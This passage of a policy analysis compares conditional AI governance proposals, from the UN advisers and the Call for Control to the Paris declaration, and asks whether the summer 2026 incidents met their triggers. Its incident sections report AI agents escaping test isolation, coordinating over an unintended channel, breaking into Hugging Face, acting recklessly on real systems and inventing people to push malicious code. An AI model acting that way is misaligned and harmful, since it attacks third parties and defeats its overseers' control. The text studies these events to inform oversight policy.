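This conditional position is unusual because meeting its condition would start work on an institution rather than restrict any model. The condition is also vague, since a "prospect" of uncontrollable AI could mean a forecast by respected scientists or an existing system in a laboratory. The members named no test for any of their examples and left the decision to begin a formal process to member states, so a state that opposed an agency could deny that the condition had been met.

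The larger difficulty with the advisers' plan is that states would begin to create the powerful body only after a warning. Barten's treaty would put the institutions and obligations in place first, so that a warning could lead directly to a pause. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such a body, opened in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it to the General Assembly. The advisers themselves warned that any response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge, and they hoped that regular scientific assessments and policy talks would keep the world from being surprised. That hope was reasonable in 2024, but it depends heavily on the panel and the dialogue.

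### The panel and the dialogue

Three days after the report appeared, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared aims for digital technology in which they agreed to create both bodies. They settled the terms almost a year later, in General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel's main duty is to publish one summary report a year, based on existing research into the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States.

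States had asked for policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" reports, so the panel can describe a danger but should not tell governments what to do about it. This protects its independence, since governments have less reason to fight over the wording of a scientific summary than over a recommendation. It also means that no finding, however alarming, automatically triggers action. The panel has no right to enter a laboratory or test an unreleased model. It depends on what researchers, companies and national institutes publish, but in 2026 the best evidence about self-improving AI was in company files. Its remit also excludes military AI.

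The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, scientists and civil society. The panel presents its report there, and the co-chairs close the meeting with a non-binding summary. The advisers had wanted two meetings a year, but states agreed to one, lasting up to two days. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. A yearly meeting suits officials who want to exchange experience, but it is a poor way to handle a warning because frontier developers may release several models between meetings.

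States therefore took up two of the seven recommendations fairly quickly, though in a weaker form, and these were the two that a conditional scheme most needs. They created a source of warnings and a place to discuss them, but no procedure for getting from a warning to a discussion.

### The General Assembly week

The panel gave such a warning as world leaders gathered in New York, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, and his own demands go well beyond anything governments proposed that week.

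On 21 September, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". It pointed to the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The panel normally summarises published research on a yearly cycle, but it responded to this attack within about two months. However, "unravelling" describes a trend, and the panel had no agreed scale for measuring how far the safeguards had failed, so governments could agree with the warning without taking any particular action.

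On Tuesday, Guterres used his farewell address to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI and to warn against killer robots. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports that he had also been calling uncontrolled AI one of three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. Company employees had used the word "pacing" in July, and Amodei had used it a few days before the address. Also on Tuesday, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

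On Wednesday, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. One of them heads the company whose agents carried out the July attack, and another heads the company those agents attacked. All three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

Company executives had addressed the Council before, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who spoke at its first meeting on AI in July 2023. This time, the Council could discuss something that had actually happened. The requests were still modest, because common tests and disclosure would help any future institution compare models across borders but would not give it the power to stop one.

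The setting, a Security Council briefing, matters more than the requests, because the Council is the only UN body that can already impose binding duties on every member state. In 2004, for example, it required all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. It could in principle order states to report dangerous AI capabilities without a new treaty, but the United States and China can each veto such an order, and a briefing does not commit the Council to act.

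Aguirre welcomed the week's appeals but thought them insufficient. He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. Countries would bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. These measures do not depend on later evidence. They also need no new international body, which is an advantage when the General Assembly is divided. But a small country could do little alone, and market bans are weak against unreleased models, as they are in the Venice signatories' proposal.

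### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Also on 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently evaded the safeguards around tests, exploited vulnerabilities and broken into real systems. They added that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace the ability to manage the risks. They said that AI must remain under human direction and that tighter oversight must not widen the gap between countries that benefit from AI and those that do not.

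They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
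- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The last clause brings the conditional position into a text that heads of government signed. Earlier official statements had named dangerous capabilities, as 27 countries and the EU did at Seoul, or had asked for institutions. The leaders joined the two, so that a finding about what a model can do would lead to a meeting of states. In the signed text they asked UN members only to "explore" this, but Stubb was a little firmer in the Finnish announcement. He encouraged members to act to establish international bodies that could set standards, monitor their verification and convene states when certain thresholds are passed.

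The clause leaves out almost everything it would need to work, including the thresholds. The leaders could have borrowed the compute threshold already in EU law, since the Commission's president signed the Call, but the two capabilities named in the Seoul statement would fit the clause better. Canada, Germany and Singapore had also supported that statement. The leaders could also have drawn on the companies' own thresholds. An institution with the power to set standards might choose among these, but its members would then have to negotiate the most contentious part of the scheme after joining.

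The leaders also did not say who would measure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose a company in California finds during training that its new model can plan and carry out a major cyberattack without help. Under the Call's first request, evaluators would examine the model before the company deploys it, but the company might use it internally for months before that. The second request covers serious incidents, and a capability found in testing is not an incident until it causes harm. Nothing in the Call would oblige the company to tell its own government, or that government to tell anyone else, so the institution could first learn that the model had crossed the threshold from a press release.

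If the news did reach the institution, the states would meet, but the Call does not specify what they would have to do next. It does not mention a pause, extra safeguards or even a joint inspection. The closest familiar arrangement is Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which allies consult whenever one of them feels threatened. Article 4 does not promise any particular help, but any ally may invoke it. The leaders did not say whether a single worried state could summon the others over AI, or whether the institution would first have to confirm that a model had crossed a threshold.

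Even the purpose of the meeting is open to different readings. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), reproduces a summary by the news agency NTB in which the institution would summon states that cross the agreed limits. In the English text, states meet when someone crosses a threshold. The Norwegian version suggests a hearing for the offender, while the English version suggests a consultation among all the states. A government with large AI companies would find it much easier to join an institution that holds consultations than one that holds hearings.

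A duty to meet would still save the weeks that governments otherwise spend deciding whether to talk, and with whom, and would make it awkward for a government to say that it had not heard the warning. The request for trusted evaluation in every region would help, because a state that cannot judge the evidence can only side with an ally that can. Most of these benefits depend on the meeting having something definite to decide. Contingency plans like those the Venice signatories proposed would provide that, but the Call contains none.

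The legal form is also open. The General Assembly can create a new office or committee by a vote, as it did with the scientific panel, and such a body could call meetings fairly soon. It could not force a state to admit inspectors unless that state had accepted a treaty, as states did for the nuclear agency. Because the leaders asked members to build on "existing international mechanisms", members could begin with a modest body and add powers later. The advisers had a similar sequence in mind in 2024, and it carries the same risk that the body would gain its powers too late to prevent the danger.

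Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, objected that this was too slow. The title of his 28 September response calls for pressure on AI companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement". He thought the evidence from that summer had already settled the question that the Call would leave to a future meeting.

### Who signed and who did not

The first list has 22 names, from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Most countries signed through a president or head of government, and three through their foreign ministers. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in the version the Dutch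 government published, which may reflect one addition or a different way of counting.

The signatories included countries outside Europe, such as Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. The advisers of 2024 had worried particularly about countries outside the existing AI initiatives. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the models likely to cross a threshold first.

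When an NRK interviewer asked Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he more or less conceded the point. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they had, because the research frontier lies with a few companies in a few countries. That concentration is a good reason for other countries to act together, but it also means they cannot make the scheme work without the missing countries.

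The Call remains open to other leaders, but neither the United States, China nor Britain was known to have joined by early December. Britain had a competing plan, the compact that Burnham hopes to conclude at the G20, but it did move closer to Norway, one of the Call's sponsors. On 12 November, ministers from the two countries agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to explore cooperation between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, on testing advanced systems. They also wanted their initiatives on international governance to reinforce each other. The statement does not mention the Call or its thresholds, and it creates no legal obligations.

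### The Paris declaration of November 2026

Britain had signed another text that week, a declaration agreed at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. The declaration cites the Call and the Security Council briefing as groundwork. Unlike the Call, it carries the names of companies as well as governments.

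The list of signatories changed between two government publications. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups, among them LawZero, the organisation led by Yoshua Bengio. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It omits Sakana AI, which the Canadian version includes.

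The wording changed too. In the Canadian copy, the participants wanted immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy add the word "verification" to this list. Neither copy explains how verification would work, but states have found it the hardest part of a conditional scheme to discuss.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, although the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Comparing the countries on the two texts shows how little they overlap:

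| Countries | Call for Control, September | Paris declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | Not on the first list | Signed |
| Germany, Singapore, South Africa and 12 others | Signed | Not on the list of 10 November |
| China, India, the United States | Not on the first list | Not on the list of 10 November |

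The signatories made three sets of commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. They agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, a Japanese official will be able to compare a British test with a Canadian one, which any agreement on thresholds would require.

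The second set concerns responsibility. Signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout the life of a model. This adds no new obligation in a country whose authorities have no such standards for frontier AI. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate, "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already limits what evaluators can see or publish could continue to do so. Governments recognise that the law must make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

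The most concrete promise is that developers will build fail-safe mechanisms to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". This goes further than the Call, which asks for tests before deployment, and it covers the unreleased models that AISI's directors wrote about later that month. It does not cover copies that other people have downloaded. Several signatory companies publish their models' weights, and the declaration acknowledges the danger that users will remove the safeguards but sets no rule against this.

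The Paris signatories agreed to build the mechanism but did not promise to use it in any given situation, whereas the companies at Seoul had tied their promise to stop to thresholds. The Paris text is therefore weaker than the Seoul one on when to stop, although it is stronger on the means of stopping. Google and Meta, which had both signed in Seoul, did not sign the Paris text.

The third set of commitments, on warnings, comes closest to a trigger. The participants support rapid alert systems through which companies and governments would tell each other about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A worrying test result could count as such a signal, which might close the gap that the Call left between incidents and capabilities. An alert should also help states work out a collective response, but that response is undefined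 and the language is tentative. The participants "recognize the value" of better reporting and will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

The declaration contains no capability threshold. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports a complaint by the French Center for AI Safety, which co-organised the red lines campaign, that the text lacks teeth. The criticism is accurate, though fewer companies would probably have signed a document with firm limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed but their own government did not, so the other signatories would receive a warning about one of these companies' models only if the company itself chose to send it.

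## How the proposals differ, and whether the events of 2026 met their conditions

The people behind these proposals answered the four questions differently, and several left at least one of them open.

| Proposal | What counts as evidence | Who judges it | What follows | What exists beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Anthropic | A pause in training until safeguards are ready | Tests with a safety margin, safeguards for the next level |
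| Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper, 2024 | A model reaches or nears a tripwire capability | The developer, later also auditors and regulators | Safeguards, or delay if they are not ready | Tests, safeguards, industry standards |
| British policy, 2024 | Existing safeguards, laws and company promises fall short | Ministers | Legislation | AISI |
| Venice statement, 2024 | A model passes an early-warning threshold | Not fully settled; national authorities and outside experts have a part | A safety case, and expert approval if the state requires it | National authorities, registration, incident reporting, contingency plans |
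| UN advisers, 2024 | The prospect of uncontrollable AI, untraceable systems or signs of superintelligence | Member states | Work begins on a stronger institution | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Tests show an unacceptable risk | A network of AI safety institutes | The home state ensures a pause | Institutes, audits, chip tracking, inspections |
| Anthropic's third policy, 2026 | A capability threshold; for delay, also the position of competitors | Anthropic | Mostly monitoring and disclosure; delay in two situations | Risk reports, outside review, security projects |
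| Call for Control, September 2026 | A model crosses a threshold that nobody has set | Not stated | States meet | An institution that UN members would explore |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Serious cyber incidents, failures of control, other warning signs | Whoever sends the alert | An alert, then an undefined collective response | Comparable test results, shutdown mechanisms |

### Triggers, judges and responses

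Most of these proposals rely on testing what a model can do, because a test can warn of harm before it occurs. But a test that finds nothing does not prove a model safe. *Making safety commitments conditional on risks is nice* objected that companies, in their early policies, were therefore promising to respond only to "risks that we notice", and called this clearly inadequate.

Computation is easier to measure, but nobody in the table treats a large training run as sufficient reason to stop. Size can also be a poor guide to danger. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A rule that applied only to models larger than any before would not have covered that model.

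An incident is the hardest kind of evidence to dispute, but it comes later than the other kinds. Some governments already require companies to report incidents. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* gives the examples of California, whose rule covers loss of control, New York, which allows about 72 hours to report, and China. These rules get information to an official, and a conditional agreement would also specify what the official must do with it. Expert judgement is the most flexible trigger because it can draw on tests, incidents and anything else that seems relevant, but this also makes it the easiest for an unwilling government to contest.

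The events of 2026 complicated the usual choice between companies, which are well informed, and public institutes, which are more neutral, as judges. OpenAI did not know what its own agents had done, and AISI was investigated as well as investigating, because agents had also misbehaved in its tests. An international body might be less exposed to such conflicts of interest, but the only existing one, the UN's scientific panel, cannot inspect anything.

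The response affects how strict the trigger needs to be. States can hold a meeting over a false alarm with little harm, but a halt is far more disruptive, and governments will want strong evidence before they order one. Most of the proposals tie a single response to one kind of finding. A stepped scheme, in which weak evidence leads to a meeting and strong evidence to a halt, would fit the evidence dilemma better, and the Venice statement comes nearest to this.

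### The incidents of summer 2026

Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, described the summer's incidents to Parliament on 7 September. In each case, people gave an AI agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. The agents did things their operators had not expected. Some got around technical controls and reached real systems, and some tried to get real people to act for them. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel nobody had intended.

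The OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers. Some agents declined to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

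OpenAI staff had seen an agent use an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. The company did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then Hugging Face had announced an intrusion. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company believes the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

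Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to misread evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide their actions. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

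AISI's own case became known on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Seventeen of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no resulting real-world harm.

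Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together these failures despite their different causes: OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. Narayan likewise thought that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, though he added that the organisations affected had met their own countries' security standards.

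If better monitoring was enough to stop the incidents, they are weak evidence that AI is escaping human control in general. But the developers did not blame poor security alone. OpenAI called its case a "warning shot" and wrote that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. A monitoring failure also matters more if the agents behave badly when unmonitored.

### Which conditions the incidents met

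Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that researchers and policy experts thought the attack could trigger new rules. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists responses including questions from Congress, an industry pledge and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. As of 26 August, OpenAI's pause in training was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes how Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until the end of August. These decisions came after the attack, and no agreement between states required any of them.

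The incidents clearly met the condition in the Paris declaration, which calls for alerts about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. The participants wrote the declaration four months after the attack, so this is a weak test, but it shows that a condition about incidents is easy to apply.

The events of 2026 probably also met the condition that the UN's advisers set in 2024, since a "prospect" of uncontrollable AI requires only a reasonable expectation of it. The leaders who signed the Call for Control asked for roughly the response that the advisers had proposed. However, the decision lay with member states, and the American president rejected any such scheme a day after the call.

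The British conditions of 2024 were not met, largely because ministers were the judges. In early August Narayan defended voluntary testing and would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then asked him in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a statement three days later, he listed new money for biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider clearer security guidance, but he did not announce a law on frontier AI. A minister who believes that ordinary security would have prevented an incident can reasonably conclude that existing safeguards are adequate, even if they failed that summer.

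The incidents also met neither of the conditions under which Anthropic still promises to delay. Both conditions depend on how its competitors compare with it, so an accident does not directly affect whether they are met, even if it involves Anthropic's own models. The 2023 policy would not necessarily have led to a pause either, because its trigger for autonomous models was a score on a chosen set of tasks, and the incidents did not provide that score.

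Karnofsky's tripwires are too vague to say with confidence whether the events of 2026 met them. One concerns AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws. The OpenAI agents used several such flaws within days, but "dramatically" implies a comparison with skilled people, and the incident included no such comparison. Karnofsky advised developers to act when a tripwire seems near, and that advice gave OpenAI reason to strengthen its safeguards or wait.

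The Venice thresholds had no numbers, so there is no way to check whether the agents passed one. The Call for Control also gives no numbers. The related Beijing red line forbids AI systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. The July attack did little damage, but agents that could take over parts of a company's systems might have been able to do much more. An early-warning threshold is supposed to be lower than the red line, and these agents would very likely have reached any useful one.

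The conditional treaty is the hardest case. Barten's version requires a halt when AI comes too close to loss of control. In summer 2026, agents acted outside human control for days but did not threaten to take over anything. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control). The July attack was above 0, but a treaty would have to specify the level at which training stops.

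The condition is too vague to tell whether it was met, because a network of institutes might have reached different conclusions depending on who had the burden of proof. If the developer had to convince the institutes that the model was safe, OpenAI would have failed in July. If the institutes had to show that the risk was unacceptable, AISI's caution about its own incident suggests that they would have asked for more time. AISI could not say how likely the behaviour was outside tests, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

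The clearest conditional rule to come out of the summer was internal to OpenAI, which now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule sets out what triggers it, who decides, how long they have and what response follows. But it covers only OpenAI's own work, and OpenAI can change it.

### Conditions people might have written in 2020

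The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI passed reasonable triggers for a pause some time ago. It asks readers to imagine an if-then commitment, written in 2020, that required developers to pause if an AI appeared deceptive or misaligned, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. According to the post, AI has since done or nearly done all of these, so companies should now pause as if they had made that commitment, at least until safety researchers agree on the necessary protections and the companies have put them in place.

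According to the post, people could argue about whether AI has really reached each milestone, but this is unimportant because a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough for restrictions. The July attack strengthens the argument on one point, because the agents escaped from a real company's test environment, not a toy example, and entered another company's systems.

One reply is that guesses made in 2020 would have been poor triggers. "Some degree of agentic capabilities" now describes ordinary products that book travel or fix code, and a rule that stopped them all would have stopped a lot of harmless work. People in 2020 also could not have known which abilities would be dangerous together. The conditions in the post are also hypothetical, and someone writing them in hindsight can choose ones that AI has already met.

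The reply is a strong argument against using that particular list today, but it doesn't answer the post's worry that people get used to each new ability and move the line. The post compares this to a frog staying in slowly heating water. Real commitments have changed too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that when Anthropic replaced its 2023 promise, most mainstream coverage called this a retreat from its central safety commitment. A dated list at least makes such changes visible. If the people who set a threshold also record what harm they expect from it, later readers can tell whether a change is a correction or an excuse.

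The Beijing red lines are a fairer test than the imagined list, because scientists wrote them in 2024, before the incidents. Those incidents were closer to a near miss than a breach, even though the scientists drew the lines at dangers far beyond simple agency. This suggests that guesses made in advance can be useful if they concern serious harm and allow a margin.

### What a late start costs

Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a fuller account and a figure of 4.7 months. AISI measured a task's length by how long an expert would take to do it, then found the length at which each model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

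The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a trigger occurs and governments begin negotiating only then, which takes them 24 months. Alternatively, they have already agreed on a response and need three months to carry it out. If task length doubles every *d* months, after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

or 2 raised to the power of *t* divided by *d*. With a doubling time of five months, the factor is about 28 after 24 months and about 1.5 after three. A model that began with 16-minute tasks would be followed by one that could do tasks of nearly seven and a half hours in the first case, and 24 minutes in the second.

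Other estimates of the doubling time change the size of the gap but not its direction. AISI's earlier estimate, from November 2025, was eight months. AISI also calculates 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

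| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 months | 1.6-fold | 53-fold |
| 4.7 months | 1.6-fold | 34-fold |
| 5 months | 1.5-fold | 28-fold |
| 5.7 months | 1.4-fold | 19-fold |
| 8 months | 1.3-fold | 8-fold |

The illustration assumes that growth continues at a constant rate until the day the response takes effect and stops it everywhere. AISI warns that its curve does not predict the future, and the two newest models at the time were already well above it. A 28-fold increase in task length also does not mean 28 times the harm, because the tasks are self-contained and cover only some of the skills an attacker needs. Twenty-four months is the Transformer commentary's estimate for a domestic law, and a treaty could take longer. Three months is an assumption about a response that no group of states has yet tried.

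Whether three months is realistic depends on the preparation. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work inside laboratories and data centres, question staff and examine equipment. Inspectors already do this at nuclear plants and banks, but AI inspectors would need legal access and training before the alarm. In April and June 2025, IST ran exercises about a loss of control at a frontier laboratory and found that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Lawfare warns that leaders who do nothing now may have to act under intense time pressure, without the necessary infrastructure or shared trust.

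The illustration counts time from when the trigger occurs, but someone has to notice the trigger first. OpenAI took almost two months after the first sign of the message board to understand the attack. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January and came to light in August. With a doubling time of five months, a seven-month delay adds about 2.6-fold growth before anyone can begin to respond.

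A government can compensate for a slow response by setting the trigger lower. On the same assumptions, a three-month response requires a trigger at about two-thirds of the dangerous level, and a 24-month negotiation requires one at about 1/28 of it. A warning at that level would be very weak evidence of danger, and most governments would probably ignore it.

### Braking before the dangerous capability

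Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes setting the triggers early and agreeing on the response at the same time. In a May commentary, Wagman (2026) described waiting until after a catastrophe to govern AI as "surrender". By September she was focusing on the narrower mistake of waiting to step in until a model can already copy itself, escape control or cause a catastrophe.

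Wagman thinks the United States and China need not agree about privacy, censorship or the values AI should serve. Neither country gains from AI that escapes oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster, so they could agree on indicators that such a danger is approaching. She suggests:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
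- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- methods of development that leave people much less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

When these indicators show that a dangerous capability is approaching too fast for the safeguards to keep up, the two countries would slow or pause specified development steps before it arrives. Wagman considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit for AI.

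Wagman's plan handles the timing problem better than most of the others because it combines a low trigger with a ready response. It also uses several indicators, so a government would not have to rely on one ambiguous test. But Wagman gives no numbers, so several indicators might already have been present in 2026. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration could count as one, and the concealed test results that de Zoete and Burnikell described in their letter could count as another. Someone would still have to judge whether safeguards were keeping up, and companies, institutes and governments had disagreed about that all year.

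Early indicators also produce more false alarms. A country could buy a large number of chips for hospitals or weather forecasting, and its rival might mistake this for preparation for a dangerous training run. A graduated response is therefore important. An unusual purchase could justify an inspection, whereas a halt should require several indicators together.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be so likely to be detected, and so damaging to the cheater, that each side finds it rational to comply. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, an obstacle that better inspection would not remove. He also argues that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual agreement. Slowing AI development early makes such an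 agreement harder in one respect, because it would lock in the current ranking while both countries still expect to gain from competing.

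## Who holds the position, who rejects it, and their reasons

Most views on conditional rules combine a judgement about the risk from AI with a judgement about who would bear the burden of responding to it. For example, the Chinese government could refuse a deal because it would keep China in second place, without denying that AI is dangerous. Critics often suspect that people base their judgement of the risk on who would bear the burden, and sometimes the critics have evidence.

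### Supporters and their reasons

The people and governments that favour conditional rules have different things at stake.

| Supporters | Main stated reason | What a binding response would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Nobody knows how fast the danger will grow, and people who disagree about it can accept the same trigger | Little, unless they work with AI companies |
| Policy researchers | Verification and law take years to prepare | Little |
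| States without leading AI companies | They cannot control the technology alone, and they want a share of its benefits | Slower access to new models |
| States with testing institutes | Rules that come before understanding may be needless or wrong | Some growth, and perhaps the companies' cooperation |
| Developers | A company that stops alone falls behind less careful ones | Revenue, and their lead if rivals continue |

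Scientists, including Bengio and colleagues in their Science paper, have argued that the uncertainty is itself a reason for agreement. The paper's co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Tsinghua University published a full Chinese translation. In *AI red lines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explains that he signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines because he thought people had tolerated too much. He signed even though he could not fully endorse its word "soon" and disagreed with its account of what current models do.

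The UN's scientific panel, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, restated the evidence dilemma in its first report in July 2026. According to Brookings, the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the panel's work.

Policy researchers place more emphasis on the time that preparation takes. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), the American research organisation RAND has proposed a strategy in which the United States keeps its options open, because nobody knows which course will turn out best. The government would immediately fund better information about frontier AI at home and abroad, technology to verify possible agreements, regulatory expertise and emergency plans. RAND wants to secure American advantage as well as human survival, so an official who cares mostly about advantage could still accept much of the preparation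 that a conditional treaty needs.

In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI says that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now do frontier AI research, which might compress years of progress into months. It calls the evidence preliminary but still thinks heads of government urgently need to prepare. The legal scholar Jon Truby wants the UN to back a plan with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication. According to NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he argues that states already have relevant duties, such as preventing harm across borders.

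The concentration of computing power matters a great deal to states without leading companies. The UN panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving a tenth for all other countries. Their leaders, including those who signed the Call for Control, therefore ask for access to expertise along with oversight. Some have also not committed to either power. Singapore signed the Call and in September was considering an invitation to join a Chinese-led AI bloc, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

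Having a testing institute does not by itself make a government favour conditional rules. British ministers used theirs to justify waiting for better evidence. The United States has a comparable centre, which agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their models, but the US president rejects international governance.

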